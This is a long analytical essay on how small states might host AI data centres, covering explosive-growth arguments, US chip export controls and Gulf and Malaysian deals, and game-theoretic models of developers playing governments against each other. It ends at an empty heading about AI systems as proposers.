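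Economic statistics don't show such a speed-up yet, and the world economy still grows by about 3 percent a year. Shulman says this is because computers have so far done only a small part of the economy's work. In the past, he told 80,000 Hours, doubling computing raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise towards a full doubling as AI takes over more tasks. Slow growth today is therefore compatible with his argument but doesn't support it, and a rise in the revenue gained from each doubling of computing would be better evidence than a forecast.

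Binder himself says that current systems are not close to AGI and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are far simpler than building a power station. The evidence from existing hosts is also discouraging, since Georgia collected far less tax from its data centres than it gave up. All this is a weak guide to an economy with AGI, but a government that offers generous terms now in the hope of explosive growth later is taking a large gamble.

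### Whether other countries would hold back

Governments have restricted valuable technologies before. Safety rules made nuclear power too expensive in most countries, and Germany shut down its reactors. Shulman thinks AI is different because a few permissive countries couldn't do much with nuclear power on their own. France generates cheap nuclear electricity but can't supply the whole world. A country with robot factories could sell to everyone and keep expanding. Having too few civilian reactors also didn't leave any state militarily helpless, whereas the great powers all either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them.

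The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people who had become ten times richer in a few years might prefer safety to more income, and that countries might agree to slow down. Shulman partly agrees. He hopes the world wouldn't go at full speed, and says even an enthusiast for growth might settle for an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. But each country would fear that the others weren't slowing down. He thinks the fear of military defeat is the strongest pressure to loosen restrictions, and that growth could slow significantly if the great powers found a way to limit that fear.

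Shulman claims that stopping robot industry would take much wider cooperation than stopping nuclear power did, not that restrictive countries must give in. Binder similarly argues that a ban would have to cover every country that could import or develop the robots, and that "Someone would say yes."

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain, which from the 1780s to the 1840s tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a leader struggles to stop others from copying its technology, but weaker evidence about an agreement in which the leaders also restrain themselves. Advanced AI chips are also harder to copy than spinning machines, which Britain's rivals could build once they had seen one. Very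 few countries can make the chips, so a small state that agrees to host powerful AI may still be unable to buy the ones it needs.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, has asked whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He starts from the idea that growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one is 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up, so once economies on this path double every two years, its lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes it 128 times larger.

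For most small states this is bad news, because they start far behind. Trade makes it worse, because countries that trade with each other grow together, and a country that cuts itself off can outgrow the rest only if it already produces more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States from about 25 percent to about 70. The same rise would take the small economy in the example to between 3 and 4 percent.

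Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to work with them, and much of the new industry might develop abroad. A small host would benefit at first because it could use AI it didn't develop, but the same openness would later help its rivals catch up.

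Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, a case closer to that of a small state. In his example, the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company has nine months before others match its AI, so its capital would have to double every month. He first thought this unlikely because he expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but he later found it more plausible that technology would have improved enough by then. At the usual ratio of capital to output, the small economy would have about $2 trillion of capital and need almost eight doublings. With a doubling time of one year, its lead would again have to last nearly eight years.

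In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. A small population is a handicap mainly in the first phase. They also ask whether an authoritarian state could become industrially dominant even if a rival reached AGI first. Such a state might be able to clear land and approve power plants faster than a democracy, and several of the small states with money and energy to offer are Gulf monarchies.

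#### Zones for robot factories

Large countries may not have to choose between restriction and growth. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario for the next few years in which AI takes over its own research and soon surpasses people. In that scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an arms race leads the United States and China to automate over public objections, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a forecaster says that if people kept AI under control, most lives might stay much the same while robot factories in nearby "special economic zones" made everything people needed.

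Zones like these would weaken Shulman's argument for small states. The United States could keep strict building rules in its cities and suspend them in part of a desert, just as a large country can offer a low tax rate only to mobile investors. The UAE would then be competing with Nevada, which is already inside the American market. A small host would gain the most before large countries opened their own zones.

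How quickly AI would speed up growth is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which shortages of computing power, slow factory construction and regulation stretch the change over decades. A slower change would give a small state more time to prepare, but it would also face more rivals by the time the large gains arrived.

### Who would get the income

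A country's output is what people and machines produce on its territory. Its residents' income is the share of that output they receive, plus whatever they earn abroad. The two are usually close, but they could differ enormously in a country full of foreign-owned robot factories, because the factories would pay almost no wages.

Suppose the small economy's output rises from $0.5 trillion to $50 trillion, and foreign companies own all the new industry. If the government taxes the $49.5 trillion of new income at 15 percent, it collects $7.4 trillion. Output rises a hundredfold, but residents' income rises only about sixteenfold. At a tax rate of 1 percent, residents' income only doubles. To multiply residents' income by 100 with a 15 percent tax, the host would need about $330 trillion of new income on its territory, three times what the world produces today.

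The tax rate would depend on competition between hosts. While only one country allows the factories, it can tax them heavily, because the owners cannot build anywhere else. Once a second country with equally good sites allows them too, owners can choose whichever taxes them less, and nearly identical hosts will undercut each other until they have given up almost all they stood to gain. This creates a tension in Shulman's argument, because the more countries the UAE's example persuades to follow, the less the UAE can charge.

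Rapid growth also weakens a host's hold on finished factories, even though the owners can't move them. If the owners' industry doubles every year and they put all their new machines elsewhere, the plants they leave behind will be 1/32 of their industry after five years.

A small host's position improves again once industry has filled the best land or used up the available energy, because even a country with many rivals can then charge for what it has. Shulman points out that a government could auction rights to natural resources without discouraging production, since nobody can make more land. This would help the UAE far more than Singapore, because the UAE has about 130 people per square kilometre and Singapore has about 8,000. If waste heat set the limit instead, governments might share out the right to emit it by population, which would leave small states with very little. Much of the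 remaining space and sunlight is over the oceans, outside any state's territory.

The host also has to share the gains with whoever supplies the AI. Davidson gives the example of American AI that tells German workers how to build robots in German factories. If one company controlled the best AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of it. Either way, production would take place in Germany, where the government could tax it. But production has often done little for the people who live near it. European companies owned many of the mines and plantations in Europe's colonies, and much of the profit went to Europe.

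A small state with savings could also buy shares in the industry it hosts. If the UAE's investment funds owned a fifth of the factories in the example and the government taxed the profits at 15 percent, the country would receive 32 percent of the new income and its residents' income would rise about 33-fold. The funds could buy shares in factories abroad too, and would then gain even if the industry went elsewhere. A poor state couldn't afford shares and would depend on tax alone.

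Even a small share of the gains could persuade a cautious government to host powerful AI. A 1 percent tax on the new income in the example raises about $0.5 trillion a year. A host that bears 0.1 percent of a $100 trillion disaster, as in the earlier example, loses $0.1 trillion. A government that weighed only its residents' money would accept the project even if the disaster were certain. The calculation does not apply if the disaster would kill those residents, but for other kinds of harm it suggests that explosive growth would make small states much harder to deter.

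### Whether a small state could keep its gains

Binder argues that a state with few people and an automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous state without one, because machines would build and use the weapons. That may eventually be true, but in the early years the state would have valuable factories and few weapons, and its neighbours would know that it was about to become much stronger. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990, and Kuwait regained its territory because the United States and its allies fought for it. Iran's threats against data centres in the Gulf in 2026 show that AI sites can become targets too.

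Davidson deliberately left military intervention out of his analysis. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told him this was a serious gap, because nuclear weapons make a country's power much less dependent on the size of its economy. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson replied that enough growth might eventually let a country disarm a nuclear rival. If Winter-Levy is right, wealth alone would do little to protect a small host without nuclear weapons. The host would probably need a powerful ally, which could ask for a share of the gains or a say in what the factories make.

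The government might also withhold the gains from its own people. Norway and Alaska share their oil income widely, while elites in some other oil states take most of the income for themselves. Shulman and Binder worry that a government with robot factories and robot police would no longer need its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and could ignore them. Shulman thinks the freedom to emigrate would offer some protection, if another country would let people in.

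He advises the smaller allies of the leading AI powers to bargain early. The Netherlands has the only company that makes machines for printing the most advanced chips, and he told 80,000 Hours that the country should seek assurances, perhaps by treaty, of a fair share of the benefits while the United States still depends on its help. He also thinks it should develop enough AI expertise of its own to check whether the promises are kept. A small host could ask for the same in return for its land and electricity, but it would have much less to bargain with than the Dutch because many countries have both.

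## How chip suppliers and great powers limit who can host

A government that offers a developer land, electricity and low taxes may still get no AI data centre, because it can't supply the chips. Three companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The US government decides where many of the chips may go, so a small state may need American consent before it can host a large data centre.

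### From a host's request to working chips

Suppose a small state has a site with enough electricity and wants to install 10,000 Nvidia chips there. The table shows who could stop the state at each step.

| Step | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Nvidia | Serves other customers first or sets conditions |
| Manufacture | TSMC, ASML and their governments | Limit production or restrict exports |
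| Export | US Commerce Department | Refuses a licence or attaches conditions |
| Shipping | Countries on the route and the host's own customs | Hold the shipment |
| Use | US Commerce Department | Requires a new licence if the customers change |
| Replacement, after three to six years | All of the above | Refuse the next order |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can block shipments of chips that never pass through the United States, because American law covers many products that foreign companies make with American technology. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to more than 40 countries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The list included the Gulf states, as well as Uzbekistan and Vietnam, which both offer tax breaks to technology companies. BIS said it would normally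 approve these licences unless the destination was China or another country under an American arms embargo, or the buyer was owned by a company from such a country. Trinidad and Tobago and Argentina were not on the list.

Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. A Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear.

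A host also has to plan around American rules that change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. It would have capped the number of chips that India, Singapore and Malaysia could buy (Chatham House, *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider*, 2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it began making deals with individual governments instead.

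### The United Arab Emirates

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework that would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Work also began on a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The US government approved the first exports in November 2025, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). He said the first 200 MW of the campus would start running "very soon", but didn't say how many chips were in the batch. The wait for export licences may not have delayed the campus much, since a large site in the UAE takes nearly two years to build anyway.

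In return, the UAE accepted strict security rules for the chips, with joint American oversight, and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is nearly three times what the UAE produces in a year, so it may not invest the full amount. It will also own the assets it buys, so the money is not simply given away. The ambassador also said the country was "not hedging" between American technology and anyone else's.

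In July 2026 the United States loosened its controls further. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips, though everyone else in the country still does. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the approved companies include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42.

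The rule gives the two Emirati companies until 6 April 2027 to become American. If they don't, they must apply again to keep their access. If they do, the UAE would keep the data centres on its soil, while the United States would gain more authority over the firms that run them.

BIS justified the rule partly by the UAE's help in the 2026 war with Iran and its investments in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that chips might reach China, and that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump crypto company. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the rule would end debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42. But a later administration could require licences again, so the UAE can't be sure the rule will last, just as a developer can't be sure a host will keep its tax promises.

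Few small states could copy this arrangement, because the UAE had a very large investment fund and a military role that the United States valued. The UAE is the only member of its new export group that doesn't belong to the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created an AI company called Humain in May 2025. That month, Nvidia announced it would supply Humain with 18,000 chips at first and hundreds of thousands over five years. In November 2025 the US government approved the purchase of 35,000 chips, although Humain expected to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. The first Nvidia shipment arrived soon afterwards, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*.

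In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a further 27,000 chips, which would draw up to 84 MW. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that about 6,000 were due from late 2026. The other 21,000 should follow from mid-2027, but the companies hadn't signed final agreements for those. The 84 MW is less than 3 percent of the 3 GW of capacity Humain wants by 2030.

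| | Announced | Approved by the US government | Delivered or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips; 5 GW campus | Thousands of chips (November 2025); licence-free access for listed users (July 2026) | First batch by May 2026, size not given |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years | 35,000 chips (November 2025) | First Nvidia batch after the November deal, size not given; AMD systems running by August 2026 |

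The AMD figure comes from a company announcement in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The gap between what Saudi Arabia announced and what it received doesn't show that the US government held the chips back, since Humain also needed buildings, power and customers.

Saudi Arabia also pledged in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, and Luma agreed to move some of its computing to the kingdom. Luma's chief executive told Semafor that the American approvals had removed the biggest uncertainty about using Saudi data centres. An export licence can therefore help a host attract customers as well as obtain chips.

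### Malaysia

At first, Malaysia didn't need a special deal, because exporters could send it advanced chips without a licence. It became one of Asia's main hosts, and Chinese companies became important customers. People in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 GW of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

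American officials worried that traders could smuggle chips from Malaysia to China, or that Chinese companies could rent the chips in Malaysia. Renting was legal because export controls applied to shipping a chip, not to using it over the internet. In July 2025, after pressure from the United States, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but this did not restrict renting.

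The US government closed most of this gap in November 2026, after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips and denies the allegations, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company that meets reporting requirements. The US government can add more countries later, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out.

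The second part applies to data centres everywhere. An operator needs a licence to give a company from China, or from any other country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would draw only about one megawatt. The rule can also cover chips installed years ago if a data centre later starts renting them to such a company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had these customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

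Malaysia's finance ministry said the country would comply with the new US chip curbs, but its officials lacked the information to do so. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Data centres had never had to disclose their customers. The government plans to make them report how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they import, and expects to present a data centre bill in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

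The economic damage may be small. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case, the rule could cut Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes that data centres lose six months of operation and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy was growing at 5.5 percent at the time. The loss would be small partly because much of the money spent on a data centre goes to foreign chip suppliers.

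The rule may affect who owns Malaysia's data centres more than how many there are. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that analysts expect American cloud companies to gain ground because they can still get chips without a licence. By November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating.

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, argues that such policies tend to help countries that already have the largest technology companies. The exemption for American companies fits her argument, but it also has a security purpose, since the US government can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one for breaking its rules.

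The US government has meanwhile relaxed its controls on China itself. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). If Chinese companies can buy good chips directly, they have less reason to rent them in Malaysia.

### What the United States and China offer

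The great powers also try to attract hosts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of American companies offer a country chips, data centres, models, security and applications in one package, and the US government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. A small state with few engineers may find this easier than buying each part separately, but it could then depend on the same group of companies for every part.

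The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build a coalition of countries that can secure the AI supply chain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step. They note that the administration also plans an investment consortium but has said little about how the wider coalition would work.

OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025 to help governments build AI infrastructure, and said it was coordinating the work with the US government. Chatham House sees such offers from American companies as part of an effort to make countries choose between American and Chinese technology.

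China can offer fewer chips than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips in 2025, and its own companies want all it can make. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable models that anyone can download and run, including on American chips. Chinese state banks have financed telecommunications networks that Huawei built in Africa and Asia, and could finance data centres too. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could give small states a say in AI rules that they may not get from the United States.

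### How rivalry helps a small state and a forced choice hurts it

Suppose access to American chips is worth $10 billion to a small state. If no other country can supply chips, the United States could ask for concessions worth almost $10 billion. If China makes an offer worth $2 billion, the United States can't ask for more than $8 billion, because the state would then do better with China. The state gains from the rivalry even if it never accepts the Chinese offer.

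A small state can also ask to be paid for turning the rival away. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The US government wanted that equipment gone, so G42 could offer its removal as well as money.

But a state that has made this choice loses part of its bargaining power. Suppose replacing its American systems and retraining its engineers would now cost the state $2 billion. The Chinese offer is then worth nothing to it, and the United States could ask for almost $10 billion when the chips need replacing. A demand for exclusivity also stops the state from combining American chips with Chinese loans or networks.

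The US government has pressed countries to choose between American and Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 of those chips, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Threatening to buy Chinese chips gives a country little leverage if buying them could end its access to American ones, especially while China has so few to sell.

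Chatham House thinks many countries will still try to avoid choosing between great powers, as they have for decades. It advises them to accept dependence where they can't escape it, as with semiconductors, and to insist on open software and systems that work together, so that they can change suppliers later. It also suggests that middle powers could build public AI models and share the infrastructure, but admits that this may be a "moonshot". A small state couldn't pay for one alone.

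### The case for spreading compute among allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to rely on a broad group of democracies instead of building everything at home or in the Gulf. They argue the United States will run short of electricity and public support. AI data centres will probably need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, while the American grid added only about 50 GW of comparable capacity between 2000 and 2023. Many customers will also want data centres nearby, for speed or because the law requires it.

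The Gulf states can't fill the gap alone. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of what the United States did. They also have close ties to China, and they have dangerous neighbours. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how a war could affect the value of a data centre in the UAE. A six-month construction delay and moderately higher building and insurance costs would make it worth 1.7 percent less than one in the United States. A one-year delay and larger cost increases would widen the gap to 7.8 percent and move the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries studied. Some companies are already adapting. The Emirati AI company Aleria had considered building one large centre, but executives in the region now talk of spreading computers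 across several sites, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

Under the Carnegie proposal, the United States would give coalition members better access to chips, and members would follow shared standards on matters such as data centre security. Members would also speed up approval of each other's investments and accept each other's safety tests. Some small economies could benefit. Finland comes close behind the UAE and the United States in the three researchers' ranking, thanks to quick permits and plentiful wind power. A small state outside the coalition would find it harder to get chips, whatever taxes or rules it offered.

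One objection is that more sites mean more places where spies could steal a model or smugglers could take chips. A thief needs to break into only the least secure site, so the shared standards would have to work in every member country. Malaysia's difficulty in finding out who imports chips suggests that some governments would need years to make the standards work. However, spreading the computers widely would limit the damage an enemy could do by destroying one site.

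Members would also remain dependent on the United States. A data centre in Finland would still need American chips and regular updates to American models, and a future US government could withhold either during a trade dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that allies have reason to worry, but think those allies can't do without American technology. Chatham House says middle powers gave up control of their digital infrastructure to American companies 20 years ago, and warns that they may lose too much if they do it again.

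The proposal also rests on the claim that AI would be safer in democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments hide failures, citing the Chernobyl nuclear accident. They add that a clear lead would let democracies take more care. This is plausible, but it depends on the leading governments using their lead that way, and the United States removed several of its AI safety requirements in January 2025.

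### How long the chip limit could last

China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and is still spending heavily. It also generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so it has enough power for any chips it can make. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of the American total, a smaller share than their upper estimate for 2025.

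Even if China's chip output starts at 2 percent of America's and doubles every year relative to it, China would need almost six years to catch up. It could export useful numbers of chips sooner, since a small state might want only 10,000. But each chip sold abroad would be one fewer for China's own developers, so the Chinese government would need a strong political reason to supply a small host.

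Better training methods could weaken the limit sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,600 in four years and 550 in five. By then the number needed would be below the American limit on renting to Chinese companies, and almost any host could get that many.

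The small host would still be about five years behind, because the leading developers would use the same methods to train much stronger models on far more chips. It would therefore be a poor place to build a commercial rival to OpenAI. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon today would be just as dangerous in five years, unless defences had improved. So chip controls could keep small states out of the most profitable part of the industry long after the controls had stopped limiting some of the dangers.

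### Sanctions and force

If chip controls fail, a great power could punish the host directly. According to The Vanguard USA, the US government says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule, and may restrict imports from them or blacklist companies. It has already blacklisted several companies connected to Megaspeed, and Malaysia promised to tell its data centres not to serve them. A small state that sells much of its output to the United States would struggle to resist such pressure.

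A state could also use force to stop another from hosting powerful AI, though this is less likely. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres during a war with the United States showed that a state can damage a data centre from abroad, although there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing AI. A government that believed a foreign AI project threatened its survival might consider a similar attack.

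## How one party can play many governments against each other

Governments that want to host AI often deal with the same few companies and usually negotiate separately, so a company can choose which government to approach first and what to offer each one. This matters most when a deal with one government harms the others, for example by letting a developer skip a safety test on a model that people everywhere will use. The company may then get governments to accept terms that they would all be better off refusing.

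### Three states and one offer

Suppose a developer asks three states to host parts of a project under loose safety rules. If any of them accepts, each of the three suffers an expected loss of 10. Every state that accepts also receives 3. The table shows the net payoff for a single state.

| | Both others refuse | At least one other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The state refuses | 0 | −10 |
| The state accepts | −7 | −7 |

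As in the earlier example of four countries, each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Two outcomes are therefore stable: all refuse and lose nothing, or all accept and lose 21 in total. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) uses the stag hunt as one of its two basic settings for classifying divide-and-conquer strategies.

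The developer can succeed even if the states trust each other to refuse. It can offer one state 11, which is more than the 10 that state would lose, so the state accepts no matter what the others do. The other two now lose 10 whether or not they accept, so they will take almost any payment. The developer pays little more than 11 in total, and the three states together are about 19 worse off than if they had all refused.

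The developer may not have to pay the 11. Suppose it approaches the states in turn, and everyone knows it would pay the last one 11 rather than give up. The second state then knows that if it refuses, the third will take the deal, so it accepts almost nothing. The first state can foresee this, so it accepts almost nothing too. If the three states could bargain together, the developer would have to pay them more than 30 in total.

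Refusal also becomes harder to sustain as the number of states grows. Suppose each of the others is 95 percent likely to refuse. With two others, the chance that both refuse is about 90 percent, so a state that refuses saves 9 on average and gives up 3. With 24 others, the chance that they all refuse is 29 percent. Refusing then saves 2.9 on average, slightly less than the 3 it gives up, so the state does slightly better by accepting.

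### The theory of exclusive contracts

Economists developed this reasoning to explain how a monopoly might keep out a rival by getting customers to promise not to buy from the rival. Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that this shouldn't be profitable. A monopoly price costs customers more than the seller gains, so the seller can't afford to compensate them for making that promise.

In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley showed how a seller could profit from paying customers to sign exclusive contracts. In one of their examples, the seller earns 10 from each of 100 customers if no rival appears, and each customer loses 14. The rival stays away if 90 customers sign. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the seller would earn. If the seller instead approaches customers one by one, it can pay the first 70 a total of 980. It then needs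 only 20 more signatures, and paying 280 for them would be worthwhile because it would earn 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those customers know this, so each of them expects the rival to stay away even without their own signature, and they sign for nothing.

Director and Levi's argument still holds if the rival would enter the market for a single customer, because then anyone who refuses to sign gets the lower price. The contracts therefore work only when a customer can't protect itself by refusing alone. Refusing alone can be even less effective for a government that doesn't want AI hosted anywhere, because a developer that needs one site needs only one government to agree, whereas the monopoly needs 90 of 100 customers to sign.

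Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the theory in 2000 by showing that a seller who can offer different customers different terms doesn't have to rely on the customers' failure to coordinate. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accepted the improvement in a reply that year, titled *Naked Exclusion* like their first paper, but stressed that such exclusive contracts are profitable only under limited conditions. Clear examples are hard to find, and the best-known American court cases on exclusive contracts don't fit the theory well.

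The general result comes from Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, which covers one proposer who deals with many parties. If the proposer can commit to public offers and the parties settle on the outcome it prefers,

proposer's profit = everyone's total gain − the sum of what each party would get by refusing alone

A deal with one state lowers what the others get by refusing, which raises the developer's profit. Suppose the project is worth only 5 to the developer, and the three states lose 30 in total if they all accept. The total gain is then 5 − 30, or −25. But each state would get −10 if it alone refused, or −30 across the three. The developer's profit is the total gain minus these refusal payoffs, −25 + 30, or 5, so the project goes ahead even though it destroys six times as much value as it creates. Segal proves that when deals harm those who refuse, the proposer never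 makes too few of them and often makes too many, as long as the total gain depends only on how much trade takes place and all trades come in the same units. Vote buying works similarly, since each voter who sells makes the others' votes worth less.

Weaker parties benefit from talking to each other only in some cases. In an experiment in *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008), buyers who could talk before deciding were harder to exploit, and sellers made them better offers. But when the seller could also offer different terms to different buyers, exclusion became more common again. Sellers tried to divide buyers more often when the buyers could talk.

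### Developers and governments

This theory adds little to the auction model for an ordinary data centre, which does other countries little harm beyond some lost tax revenue. It applies better to concessions whose effects cross borders, such as waiving safety tests or promising not to inspect what runs on the servers.

A developer can also play governments against each other when they fear that a particular rival will get the project. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analyse sales in which each buyer cares who else might win. Suppose a site for military AI is worth 5 to each of two hostile neighbours, and each loses 8 if the other gets it. Each will bid up to 13, the value of the site plus the loss it avoids. The winner pays 13 for something worth 5 and ends up at −8, the same as the loser. Both would have been better off if the developer had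 never come, but neither can gain by staying out of the bidding.

A government can defend itself by insisting on the best terms the developer gives anyone. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies what happens when the proposer must offer every party the same contract. In the three-state example, the developer could no longer pay one state 11 and get the others to accept for almost nothing. To break up a joint refusal, it would have to offer each of the three more than 10, for a total above 30. The rule wouldn't help states that already expect each other to accept, and it would be hard to apply to incentive packages that mix tax relief with land and power.

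Secrecy can help the governments too. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) finds that a seller can't keep a rival out by paying some buyers more than others if buyers can't see each other's offers, under certain assumptions about what buyers infer from an unexpected offer. Secret offers also weakened the seller in Landeo and Spier's experiment. The other two states accept poor terms only because they know that someone has already accepted, so a developer using this strategy would want to publicize its first deal. Many announced AI deals are only memorandums of understanding, like those in Trinidad and Tobago, and a government that treats a neighbour's memorandum as a finished deal gives up bargaining power.

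None of this shows that AI developers bargain in this way. OpenAI holds talks with many governments through OpenAI for Countries, but companies normally negotiate with each customer separately. Better evidence would be a developer that gave one government unusually good terms and then used that deal to get other governments to accept worse ones.

### Paying a state to refuse

The states that would suffer can also make offers. The state that the developer offered 11 gains only 1 by accepting, so the other two could pay it 2 to refuse and save themselves 20. Outbidding the developer would be worthwhile for them until its offer passed 30. But each would prefer the other to pay, and the developer could then make an offer to one of them instead.

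Jehiel and colleagues take their main example from Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these weapons but feared that Ukraine might sell some of them, or the nuclear material inside. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million for dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. In their model, a seller can collect money from everyone who fears the sale, and earns most by not selling if the harm to others is much greater than the value to any buyer.

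Ukraine had other reasons to give up the missiles, including the cost of a working arsenal, which one estimate put at more than $5 billion a year. The case still shows that great powers will pay a weaker state not to pass on something dangerous. A small state that could credibly threaten to host a reckless AI project might ask for similar payments, and if it got them, other states would have a reason to make the same threat.

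### When the proposer is an AI system

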